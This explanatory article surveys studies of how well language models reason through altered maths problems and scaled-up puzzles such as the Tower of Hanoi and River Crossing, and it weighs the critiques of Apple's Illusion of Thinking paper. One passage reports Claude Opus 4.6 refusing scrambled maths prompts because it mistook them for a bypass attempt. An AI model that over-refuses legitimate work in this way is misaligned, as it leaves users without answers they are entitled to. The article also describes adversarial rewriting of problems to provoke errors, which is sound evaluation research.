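| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
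| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The reasoning models did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals, but worse on the hard versions. From simple to hard, o1-mini's score fell 16.49 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's fell 12.9, while GPT-4o's fell 22.6. Measured from the originals, the two reasoning models' scores fell 15.8 and 14.3 points, respectively. With 279 problems, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance cannot explain these drops.

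### Is the old method to blame?

The drop in scores does not by itself establish brittleness, because the hard versions are also more difficult mathematically. Huang and colleagues intended this, and their instructions asked for problems that need deeper understanding and more advanced skills. Finding the smallest value of x + 2/x takes more mathematics than cancelling a factor, and even a student who had never seen the original problem would find it harder.

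The hard set also mixes edits that break the original method with edits that don't. One original problem is to find the smallest positive n for which 617n and 943n leave the same remainder when divided by 18. The difference, 326n, must be a multiple of 18, so the answer is 9. The edit changes 943n to 943, so that shortcut no longer works and the answer becomes 5. In another problem, a parabola and a line meet at exactly one point, and the edit moves the unknown from the line's height to its slope. The usual method, setting the discriminant of a quadratic equation to zero, still works there.

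Huang and colleagues looked directly for misuse of the old method by comparing a model's solutions to problems it had solved in an easier form but failed in the hard form. From 20 errors inspected by hand, they attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors, and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, to memorised techniques or assumptions. The o1-mini figure is rough because it represents only eight of 20 errors, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If the old method caused 40% of o1-mini's failures on the 56 problems it had solved only in an easier form, it lowered the model's score by about 8 points, or roughly half of the drop. The other failures included calculation slips, missed cases and gaps in mathematical knowledge.

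In one published error, the problem involves three of ten people at a round table who are chosen to give presentations. The original version asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version puts the presenters in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. Only a third of the possible orders put the second presenter in the middle seat, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

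In the second example, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but sometimes answered the old question. The original problem asks for every whole number that satisfies an equation, while the hard version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest solution. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini found 10 and 13, which both satisfy the new equation, and gave both instead of only the smallest. It answered correctly in the other 15.

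A more objective sign of memorization is a wrong answer that would be correct for the original problem. This accounted for 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard set, 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61 and 5 of o1-preview's 77. These counts may include coincidences, and they miss cases like GPT-4o's, where the old method produced a new wrong answer. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a cruder test, in which maths problems had no explicit question. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time. Some of these answers may come from memory, but they may also be reasonable guesses, because a list of purchases and prices strongly suggests a question about the total.

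Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution before the hard version as an example. o1-mini then solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved, so its score stayed at 78.5%. They took the new failures as evidence that the old solution had misled the model, but o1-mini's answers vary between attempts, so some would have changed without any example. When the example was a random problem from the same subject, o1-mini scored 76.0%, so the familiar solution did no more net harm than an unrelated one.

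A later study, *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), compared how six open models worked through different versions of 115 MATH-Perturb problems. It used a language model to label each step of their written working with one or more of eleven problem-solving moves, such as splitting into cases, working backwards or arguing by contradiction. It then measured how much the mix of moves changed between versions of a problem, from 0 for an identical mix to 1 for no overlap.

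For all six models, the mix changed more on hard versions than on simple ones, which would not be expected if the models blindly reused old methods. For Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, the average difference from the original was 0.043 on simple versions and 0.066 on hard ones, with accuracy of 94% and 84% respectively. The first five steps showed the same pattern, so extra checking at the end of longer solutions does not fully explain the change.

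This is evidence against wholesale reuse, but it doesn't rule out reuse in particular cases. The averages combine correct and incorrect solutions, so the correct ones could account for much of the change. The categories are also so broad that a solution applying the wrong theorem could receive the same labels as one applying the right theorem. By contrast, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that all eleven leading models tested sometimes reproduced remembered solutions to well-known logic puzzles after small changes to the puzzles.

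The drop persisted in these newer open models. In the August 2026 paper, the six models scored 10 to 29 points lower on hard versions than on simple ones. The drop probably occurs both because the hard versions are more difficult and because the models apply familiar methods that no longer work. The inspection of o1-mini's errors gives only a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes.

### The same mathematics in scrambled text

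Another approach changes the text of a problem but not the mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) applied 13 transformations to the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. Each transformation follows a fixed rule, and the researchers confirmed that a program could reverse it exactly.

Some transformations leave the text fairly readable. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and another swaps words for their opposites and supplies a list of the swaps. Others reverse the letters of each word, or mix two problems together word by word or letter by letter. The most disruptive ones arrange the letters in a grid, for example in a "snake" that runs down the first column, up the second and so on. When a model needed a rule to restore the text, it received the rule in plain English.

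Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models lost far more, with Qwen3-30B-Thinking falling by 47% on average and Nemotron-7B, a small Nvidia model, by 53%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions. These refusals are a failure for anyone who needs an answer, but they provide no evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

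Most of the other losses seem to come from reading the text. All the models did fairly well when words were swapped or wrapped in extra symbols, and worst when the letters were rearranged. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%. The restored problem is the same either way, so the extra loss must come from restoring it, or from the effort that took.

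Language models are badly suited to unscrambling letters, because a token usually spans several letters and rearranged letters split into unfamiliar tokens. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output both scored zero when two problems were mixed letter by letter. A person with a pencil can decode such text easily, though tediously, but for a model the decoding is a second task to complete before solving the original problem, so the altered problem is not equally hard for both.

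The length limit also affected some scores, because an answer that reached 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B solved no problems when the text was written around the edge of a rectangle, and its answers there averaged 27,000 tokens, so some probably reached the limit. The limit cannot be the main reason Qwen3 scored 1% on the vertical snake, where its answers averaged only 13,000 tokens.

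Golikov and colleagues gave models several unscrambled problems in one prompt and marked only the last. All five open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models held up better. Long earlier working can therefore interfere with later mathematics even when the text is not scrambled. This may explain some of the failures on scrambled problems, because decoding produces a lot of working before the mathematics begins. The researchers did not score the decoding separately, so we cannot tell how often a model restored a problem correctly and then failed to solve it.

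### Extra symbols in university mathematics

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) uses problems with almost no words beyond the instruction to solve, so reading is barely a factor. It starts with 100 university-level problems in subjects such as integration, limits and differential equations, then adds letters, numbers and redundant expressions to produce 35,368 problems that should need essentially the same techniques.

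For example, a student can integrate x²eˣ using a standard method, integration by parts. Changing the expression to x²e^(Fx), where F is a constant, leaves the method unchanged but adds an F to keep track of. Other variants insert expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(Ax) + cos²(Ax). The models could simplify each of these inserted expressions on its own.

The average success rate fell from 74.6% on the original problems to 46.8% on the full benchmark. The table shows results without code for six of the models, all available by mid-2025. The last row shows results for SymPy, a conventional algebra program that applies programmed rules and does not learn from examples.

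| System | Original problems (%) | Full benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 16.8 |
| SymPy | 100 | 39.2 |

The top three are reasoning models, and Shalyt and colleagues describe them as markedly more robust than the rest. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the same pretrained network, but R1, which had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, kept 83% of its original score, while V3 kept 58%. Even so, the error rate of o4-mini rose from 5% to about 22%.

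These losses cannot all be due to memorisation, because SymPy, which has no training data, also lost 61 points. Its perfect starting score is partly due to selection, since the researchers used algebra software to check the original problems. It also has its own weaknesses, such as failing to recognise that two of the inserted expressions equal 1. Still, the added symbols evidently make the problems harder to work through, which may explain some of the models' losses.

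The simplest variants are better evidence of brittleness. They replace every added letter with the number 1, which makes the expression a few characters longer but mathematically identical to the original. Some results still fell by at least half. Showing GPT-4o the original problem and its answer raised its score by 27% on these variants, but by only about 5% on more heavily altered problems. So a few redundant 1s could stop older models from answering a problem they could otherwise answer.

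### Alice's brother's sisters

Larger numbers and longer expressions may make a problem harder, so a cleaner test would use small numbers and short expressions. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a question with no number above seven. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the task is to find how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

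Models answered each of four versions, with different values of N and M, at least 30 times. An early GPT-4 model answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. With 60 attempts at each, the margin of error is at most 13 points, so this gap is far too large to be due to chance, unlike many of the small drops in GSM-Symbolic.

To check whether the models lacked a necessary skill, Nezhurina and colleagues also kept the first sentence about Alice but changed the question to how many brothers her sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models answered these control questions reliably in every version. They could therefore add the numbers and identify Alice as a girl, but did not reliably combine those steps to count her among her brother's sisters.

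Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones on this family of problems, which includes similar questions about friends and harder ones about cousins or colleagues. But the scores of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied strongly between versions. This is compatible with reasoning models' steady scores when school maths problems get new numbers, because an average over a hundred different problems can stay steady while success on a few of them varies widely.

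All three of those reasoning models had appeared by January 2025, and the test is hard to repeat fairly on later models because the original question is now well known. A later model that answers it correctly may have learned the general relation or may just have trained on the question. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on problems of this type, its success rate rose from zero to a high level. New versions of the question with different relationships would be more informative.

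### Sentences chosen because they cause errors

In all these tests, people chose the changes in advance. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) instead describes an automated search for irrelevant sentences that raise a model's error rate when added to a maths problem. A person would ignore these sentences. They avoid the ambiguity of many GSM-Symbolic distractors, because a general remark about cats cannot plausibly change the answer to a sum.

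The search makes this experiment the closest of the group to the attack on the Go program KataGo. Both give the system a valid task and use an automated process to find weaknesses that ordinary testing would probably miss. The Go attacker had more control because it could respond to each of KataGo's moves and steer the game for as long as necessary, whereas an added sentence is fixed before the model starts. Developers can also filter out a known sentence more easily than they can correct a misjudgement that arises from many board positions.

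The size of the effect also matters. The Go attacker won almost every game, whereas a sentence that doubles a model's error rate from 3% to 6% would leave 94% of its answers correct. That would be a real weakness, especially if someone could exploit it repeatedly, but the model would fail far less often than the Go program did.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) describes AI agents that rewrote standard computing problems over several rounds, adapting their approach to make the problems harder for language models. Half of the comparison concerned problems in the class P, for which efficient general methods exist. Across twelve models, average accuracy on these problems fell from 86.0% with the original wording to 56.4% with the final version. On one type of problem, about finding groups of connected or unconnected points in a network, accuracy fell 52 points from 99% after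 the rewriting removed the recognisable textbook phrasing.

The other half concerned NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Accuracy on these fell less, from 61.4% to 41.9%. The models' advantage on the easier class shrank from 24.6 points to 14.5 after the rewriting, which suggests that part of it came from familiar wording rather than the difficulty of the problems.

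As with KataGo, the final scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the process searched for wordings that cause errors. The agents stopped after an average of 1.5 rounds on one type of problem that models already found difficult, and after 6.6 on the easier type. The rewritten statements may also take more work to interpret, as the scrambled contest problems did. But scores fell sharply on problems that models had solved almost perfectly, which suggests that a high score on a standard problem can depend heavily on recognising its usual wording.

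## What happens when the same puzzle is made larger?

The tests described so far changed a problem's numbers, wording or method. Researchers at Apple then kept the rules of four puzzles the same and made the puzzles larger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models solved the small versions but failed completely on larger ones. Apple released the paper in June 2025 and revised it after criticism. Iman Mirzadeh, one of its two lead authors, had also led GSM-Symbolic.

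The team turned to puzzles because scores on maths contests were hard to interpret, whereas researchers can set a puzzle's difficulty. When allowed the same number of tokens, models with and without thinking did about equally well on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. The thinking models were ahead on the 2024 AIME contest and further ahead on the 2025 one. The newer contest may have needed more reasoning, or fewer of its problems may have been in the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, but the models scored lower, which suggests contamination.

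### Four puzzles and how they grow

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the left-hand of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the whole stack to the right-hand peg. Only one disk may move at a time, it must come from the top of a stack, and it may never land on a smaller disk. This is the solution for three disks, where disk 1 is the smallest and each stack reads from bottom to top:

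| Move | Disk and direction | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | Disk 1, left to right | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | Disk 2, left to middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Disk 1, right to middle | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | Disk 3, left to right | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Disk 1, middle to left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | Disk 2, middle to right | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
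| 7 | Disk 1, left to right | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Moves 1 to 3 put the two smaller disks on the middle peg, move 4 takes the largest disk across, and moves 5 to 7 put the smaller ones back on top of it. The same plan works for any tower: move everything above the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then bring the rest back. If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1.

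One disk takes one move, so M(N) = 2^N − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Apple's instructions to the models included the seven moves above as an example of the answer format, so a correct answer for three disks proves very little.

Checker Jumping starts with N red checkers and N blue ones facing each other in a line, with one empty square between them. The two colours must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump into it over one checker of the other colour, but it can never move backwards. Each of the 2N checkers has to advance N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. Every red checker must also pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps of two squares each and leaves 2N squares to cover by sliding. The total is N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1. Four checkers of each colour need 24 moves, and ten need 120. Because checkers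 can't move backwards, every solution takes exactly this many moves, but a solver can easily get stuck before finishing.

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Two pairs need five crossings and three pairs need eleven. The boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs and three people when there are more, so the rules change slightly as the puzzle grows.

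Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks split between two stacks, and the solver must interleave them into a single stack by moving only top blocks. With four blocks, the stacks A-B and C-D must become D-B-C-A. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

### How Apple ran the test

Most of the comparisons used two matched pairs: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Apple chose these models because their thinking tokens are visible. For some measurements it added OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model trained on R1's output.

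Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, without running code or using other tools. A simulator then played through the moves in each answer, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. In the Tower of Hanoi, a legal solution counted even if it was longer than necessary.

Twenty-five attempts are enough to distinguish near-perfect performance from near-total failure, but a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. A score of zero is also imprecise, because a model that succeeds 11% of the time would fail all 25 attempts in about one test in 20.

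### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did as well as or better than their thinking counterparts and used fewer tokens. Thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that thinking delays failure but that both kinds of model face the same fundamental limits.

The results in the middle range are good evidence that thinking helps. Apple compared the models in each pair using equal numbers of tokens, giving a model credit if any of its attempts succeeded. The thinking models kept their advantage, so their lead did not come simply from writing more.

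The agreement on the largest puzzles is much less informative. Two solvers that both score zero there look the same, even if one is better or they fail for different reasons.

In Claude's written working on the easy puzzles, Apple found that Claude often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, a pattern researchers call overthinking. In one published example with two disks, it found the three-move answer and then restated it six times, at one point raising a supposed ambiguity in the question. With one to three disks, the solutions became less accurate as the working went on. With four to seven, they became slightly more accurate, and from eight on, almost none were correct at any stage. This is direct evidence that extra working can be wasted or even harmful on easy problems, though it comes from a single model.

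### Collapse past a certain size

The paper's most famous finding is accuracy collapse, a fall to near-zero accuracy once a puzzle passes a certain size. All five reasoning models and settings that Apple compared showed it, at sizes that depended on the model and the puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks but almost always failed with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts and none with nine disks. On the other puzzles, models began to fail when solutions required far fewer moves. Most models failed River Crossing from three pairs on, and accuracy in Checker Jumping had collapsed by four checkers of each colour.

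Shojaee and colleagues inferred from this that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence of its cause, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and a single bad move makes the whole answer wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds the same drop with randomly relabelled disks and attributes it to small random errors that accumulate. The failures on River Crossing and Checker Jumping support the inference better, since solutions of 11 or 24 moves are much shorter than those the same models got right in the Tower of Hanoi.

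Performance still drops sharply in newer models, but the best of them fail at harder levels. In a small test of nine puzzles, including three of Apple's, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues found that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro generally handled harder levels than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Fewer thinking tokens on harder puzzles

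As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more thinking tokens. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write fewer, although they were still well below their token limit. The decline was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Apple called this a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale.

This result is odd because a harder problem should require more work. But a token count shows only that the model stopped early, not whether more reasoning could have helped. A different training reward might change when the model stops, so calling the limit fundamental requires evidence that it persists across many kinds of models and training.

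An earlier experiment gives mixed support. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested models on Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents beside trees on a grid while matching a count for each row and column. No model solved a grid of more than 100 squares. o3-mini's token use peaked at about that size and then fell, but the other models, including DeepSeek-R1, did not show the same pattern.

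Early mistakes can also reduce the number of tokens a model uses. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, had a model solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages. Total token use fell once the puzzle reached eight disks, partly because an error in an early stage ended the run. Apple's models wrote their answers in a single response, so this cannot directly explain Apple's curve.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.2, stayed almost perfect on several simpler problems as they grew, including finding the majority value in a list, and that its thinking tokens increased in proportion to the problem's size. But none of the problems was large enough to make GPT-5.2 fail, and the decline in thinking tokens that Apple reported appeared only near the size at which models failed.

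### Supplying the algorithm

Apple next gave the models a short recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the same plan of clearing the smaller disks, moving the largest and bringing the rest back. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. Shojaee and colleagues argued that carrying out a known method should take much less work than discovering one, so the failure suggested that the models were weak at following and checking logical steps.

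They were probably right that the trouble lay in carrying out the method. But the hint may have failed to help because the models already knew the method. Claude recited the recursive method without being given it while solving the two-disk puzzle. For a familiar algorithm, the experiment therefore mostly rules out the explanation that the models failed on large towers because they could not think of a plan. It does not show that they cannot follow instructions they have never seen.

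The revised paper adds the same experiment for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again reports no meaningful gain. The supplied algorithm was a backtracking search, which tries moving each checker in turn, one or two squares forward, and backs up whenever a sequence of moves fails. A computer can run that search quickly, but someone following it on paper may have to work through many dead ends before finding the right sequence. The models still had to find the solution, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that they cannot carry out a plan.

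Checker Jumping can be solved with a direct procedure. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the optimal strategy in the prompt and asked o4-mini for one or a few moves at a time. With repeated sampling to catch errors, the model solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves.

### Where the first mistake comes

The simulator also recorded the first illegal move in each failed answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, that move usually came long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023.

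Models sometimes failed at an earlier move on a larger puzzle than on a smaller one. Some answers for 12 disks went wrong before move 50, while some for 10 disks were still correct after move 100. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models do not apply one method consistently across sizes.

The structure of the puzzle makes their argument stronger than they noted. To move disk 12 to the right-hand peg, a solver must first move the 11 disks above it to the middle peg, which requires first moving the top ten to the right. The shortest solution for 12 disks therefore begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten. A solver that follows the recursive method makes the same first 50 moves in both puzzles, while the two extra disks stay at the bottom of the left-hand stack.

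The word "sometimes" weakens the finding. A solver that makes errors at random will occasionally make one early, so among 25 attempts at each size, some 12-disk answers would fail before some ten-disk ones by chance. Evidence of inconsistency would require the typical first error to come earlier in the larger puzzle by more than chance would explain.

Models with thinking made their first mistake later on average than models without it, but the position of that mistake varied more between attempts. On the largest towers, the models without thinking occasionally got further before making a mistake.

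### A hundred moves in one puzzle and four in another

Claude could make around 100 correct moves in a ten-disk tower. River Crossing with three pairs takes only eleven crossings, yet Claude's answers broke a rule after about four, so the number of moves alone does not determine how hard a puzzle is for a model. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so models may have seen or memorised few of them.

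This explanation is a guess, since Apple had no access to the training data, and the choice of puzzle counts against it. With three pairs and a two-person boat, River Crossing is the old jealous husbands puzzle with actors and agents in place of husbands and wives. Its eleven-crossing solution has long been in print, so it is hardly scarce, though a model may not connect the two versions. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with one of Apple's reasons for using puzzles, which was to avoid contamination.

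Another possibility is that River Crossing is harder to carry out. Apple argued against this by comparing the number of possible arrangements in each puzzle. Six people and a boat can be placed on two banks in only 128 ways, including the forbidden ones, while eight Tower of Hanoi disks can stand on the pegs in 6,561 legal arrangements. But a solver who knows the Hanoi method doesn't have to search those arrangements, because a rule determines each move. In River Crossing, the solver has to check everyone on both banks after every trip, and a legal trip can lead to a dead end.

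One of Apple's examples shows Claude having trouble checking moves in a puzzle with just two pairs. Claude twice found a correct opening, in which one pair crosses and the agent rows back, but both times wrongly rejected it as against the rules. It then settled on a plan and declared it correct, although the third crossing broke the rules by putting the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was on the other bank. Apple's instructions had included a valid solution to this same puzzle as a formatting example, so lack of exposure to the solution was not the problem in this case.

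### Marcus and the edge of the training data

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), Marcus called the Apple paper "pretty devastating" for large language models. He read it as confirming his long-standing argument, made in *The Algebraic Mind* and again in 2018, that neural networks extrapolate poorly beyond their training data. He also cited his 1999 experiment, in which seven-month-old infants extended a pattern in a way standard networks of the time could not. In his view, having models write out long chains of reasoning had not removed this weakness.

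Marcus pointed out that Claude solved fewer than 80% of seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost no eight-disk ones, although the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had solved the problem by computer in 1957 and first-term students now do it routinely. He warned that success with four disks could mislead users into thinking a model had found a general solution. Apple's figures support that warning, since no one would have expected Claude to fail at eight disks from its near-perfect score on five.

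Marcus himself also raised the objection that many people make mistakes with eight disks, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. He quoted Mirzadeh's answer that Apple's case rested on the steps the models wrote out, which did not look logical, and on their failure to benefit from the supplied algorithm. It did not depend on humans having no limits. Marcus added that people tend to fail for lack of memory, which he did not accept as an excuse for a machine with gigabytes of it, and that computers were built to do long, tedious work reliably.

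That last reply changes the subject from reasoning to reliability. Reliability is a fair standard for a machine that someone plans to depend on, and a model that fails at eight disks doesn't meet it. But a person who knows the Hanoi method and loses track at move 60 still understands the puzzle, so unreliable execution alone doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding either.

The link to training data is also less certain than Marcus suggested. A larger puzzle is not necessarily outside a model's training data, and Apple could not check whether it was. As Marcus noted, programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks are freely available online. His account predicts failure on unfamiliar cases, so it fits the larger towers only if models learned mainly from small ones. It fits the three-pair River Crossing puzzle poorly, because that puzzle is neither large nor new. Four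 puzzles are also very limited evidence for his broader conclusion that models like Claude and o3 have only a remote chance of leading to human-level general intelligence.

Apple's paper makes the connection to Marcus more cautiously. After the supplied-algorithm result, it cites *The Algebraic Mind* when calling for more research into how well these models manipulate symbols.

### Did critics enlarge the games too?

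Critics of game-playing agents had discussed board size, but they argued the point without testing it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) noted that human Go players can adapt to boards from 9 × 9 to 38 × 38, boards with holes in them, and a board shaped like a map of Milton Keynes. It considered AlphaGo unlikely to adapt what it had learned as flexibly, but acknowledged that existing techniques for handling inputs of different sizes might help with board size. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) similarly said that AlphaGo and its successors could not play on a board of another size or shape without retraining from scratch.

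Changing the size of a Go board resembles Apple's test, since both check whether a skill survives a change of scale that people can handle. However, a bigger Go board calls for different strategy, while the method for three disks also works for ten. The two kinds of system would also fail for different reasons. Marcus complained that DeepMind's programmers had built a particular board into each program, which tied it to one version of one game. A reasoning model receives a puzzle of any size as text and can start on it immediately, so Apple could measure how far each model got before its first mistake.

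## How much of the puzzle failure came from the test itself?

Critics replied to Apple's paper within days, and most blamed the test. They said that some puzzles had no solution, that the longest answers could not fit in the space allowed, and that the scoring treated a model that stopped early as one that could not reason. If they were right, the test itself caused some of the reported collapse. Apple answered five objections in an appendix to the revised paper and kept its main conclusion.

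### A reply that began as a joke

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025). "C. Opus" was Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic language model. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, had asked the model to write the paper. The trade website RCR Wireless first reported it as a rebuttal from Anthropic, then corrected the article, *Anthropic fires back*. Five months later, Shin (2025) corrected the same mistake in a journal club's write-up.

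Lawsen soon explained in a post, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, that the paper was meant as satire. According to The Decoder, Lawsen called it an error-filled joke and found its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes a passage in which Lawsen describes hearing from a researcher who regularly reviewed conference submissions of about the same quality as what Lawsen had intended as "obvious satire". Lawsen also posted a corrected version with a plainer title and no AI co-author.

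Marcus treated the joke as a reason to dismiss the reply, but the reply's origin has no bearing on whether its arguments are right. Its argument about impossible puzzles is correct, but its original calculation of output length is badly wrong.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Apple kept the boat at three seats as the number of pairs in River Crossing rose. With three seats, at most five pairs can cross, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible and every answer to one scored zero. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, made the same criticism in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). Running a simple search program on each puzzle before the test would have caught the error.

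The revised paper drops these sizes. Shojaee and colleagues explain that the puzzle's dynamics change at six pairs, where the boat needs four seats, but they don't say outright that the earlier versions had no solution. They say the core finding still holds because most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. This is a good answer for the models they tested, because accuracy had already reached zero before the puzzles became impossible.

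Opus and Lawsen also complained that Apple had penalised models for correctly recognising that a puzzle was unsolvable. They gave no example of this, and a model that calls a puzzle impossible may simply have failed to solve it. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave River Crossing puzzles to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools. The model failed on every non-trivial version, including five pairs with a three-person boat, and in some cases confidently declared a solvable puzzle "logically impossible".

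*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, an independent replication, tested only solvable versions. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and three colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles with two to 100 pairs, ten times each. The model had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, and it reliably solved the 100-pair puzzle with a four-person boat. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

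The 100-pair result sounds more impressive than it is. With four seats, one pair can act as a ferry crew. They take another pair across, row back together, and repeat. Nobody is ever separated from their partner, so no rule can be broken, and the solver never has to search. For N pairs this takes

2N − 3 crossings,

or 197 for 100 pairs. Success on this puzzle is evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can keep a simple routine going for nearly 200 moves. It reveals little about whether the model can handle awkward constraints, which matter much more when five pairs have to share three seats. (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that puzzles with a three-person boat get easier again beyond five pairs because they have more solutions, but by their own solvability rule those puzzles have none.)

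The two-person results matter more for Apple's reply. A two-person boat can take at most three pairs across, and most of Apple's models failed on that three-pair puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with that boat easily. The three-pair failures were real, since the puzzle is valid, but they showed a limit of particular models, not of reasoning models in general. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues overstate their case when they say that Apple's River Crossing results depend on unsolvable puzzles, because the collapse began on solvable ones.

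### Was there room for the answer?

A Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so at some size it must exceed any output limit. The dispute is about whether the models failed at that size or well before it.

The first version of Opus and Lawsen's paper estimated the number of tokens needed for N disks as

T(N) ≈ 5 × (2^N − 1)².

The squared term comes from assuming that a model must rewrite the full list of moves at every step. Apple required only one complete list, in the final answer. The formula also conflicts with Apple's results. It implies that seven disks need about 80,600 tokens, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 80% of seven-disk puzzles with a limit of 64,000. Opus and Lawsen used the formula to calculate that the limit would allow seven or eight disks, close to where the models collapsed, but the formula gives six.

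The corrected version uses about 10 tokens per move and counts each move once:

T(N) ≈ 10 × (2^N − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The limit therefore falls between 12 and 13 disks. Khan and colleagues assumed 8 tokens per move and also found that 13 disks would not fit. Apple's original test went up to 20 disks, which would need over ten million tokens, so no model could have passed at the largest sizes.

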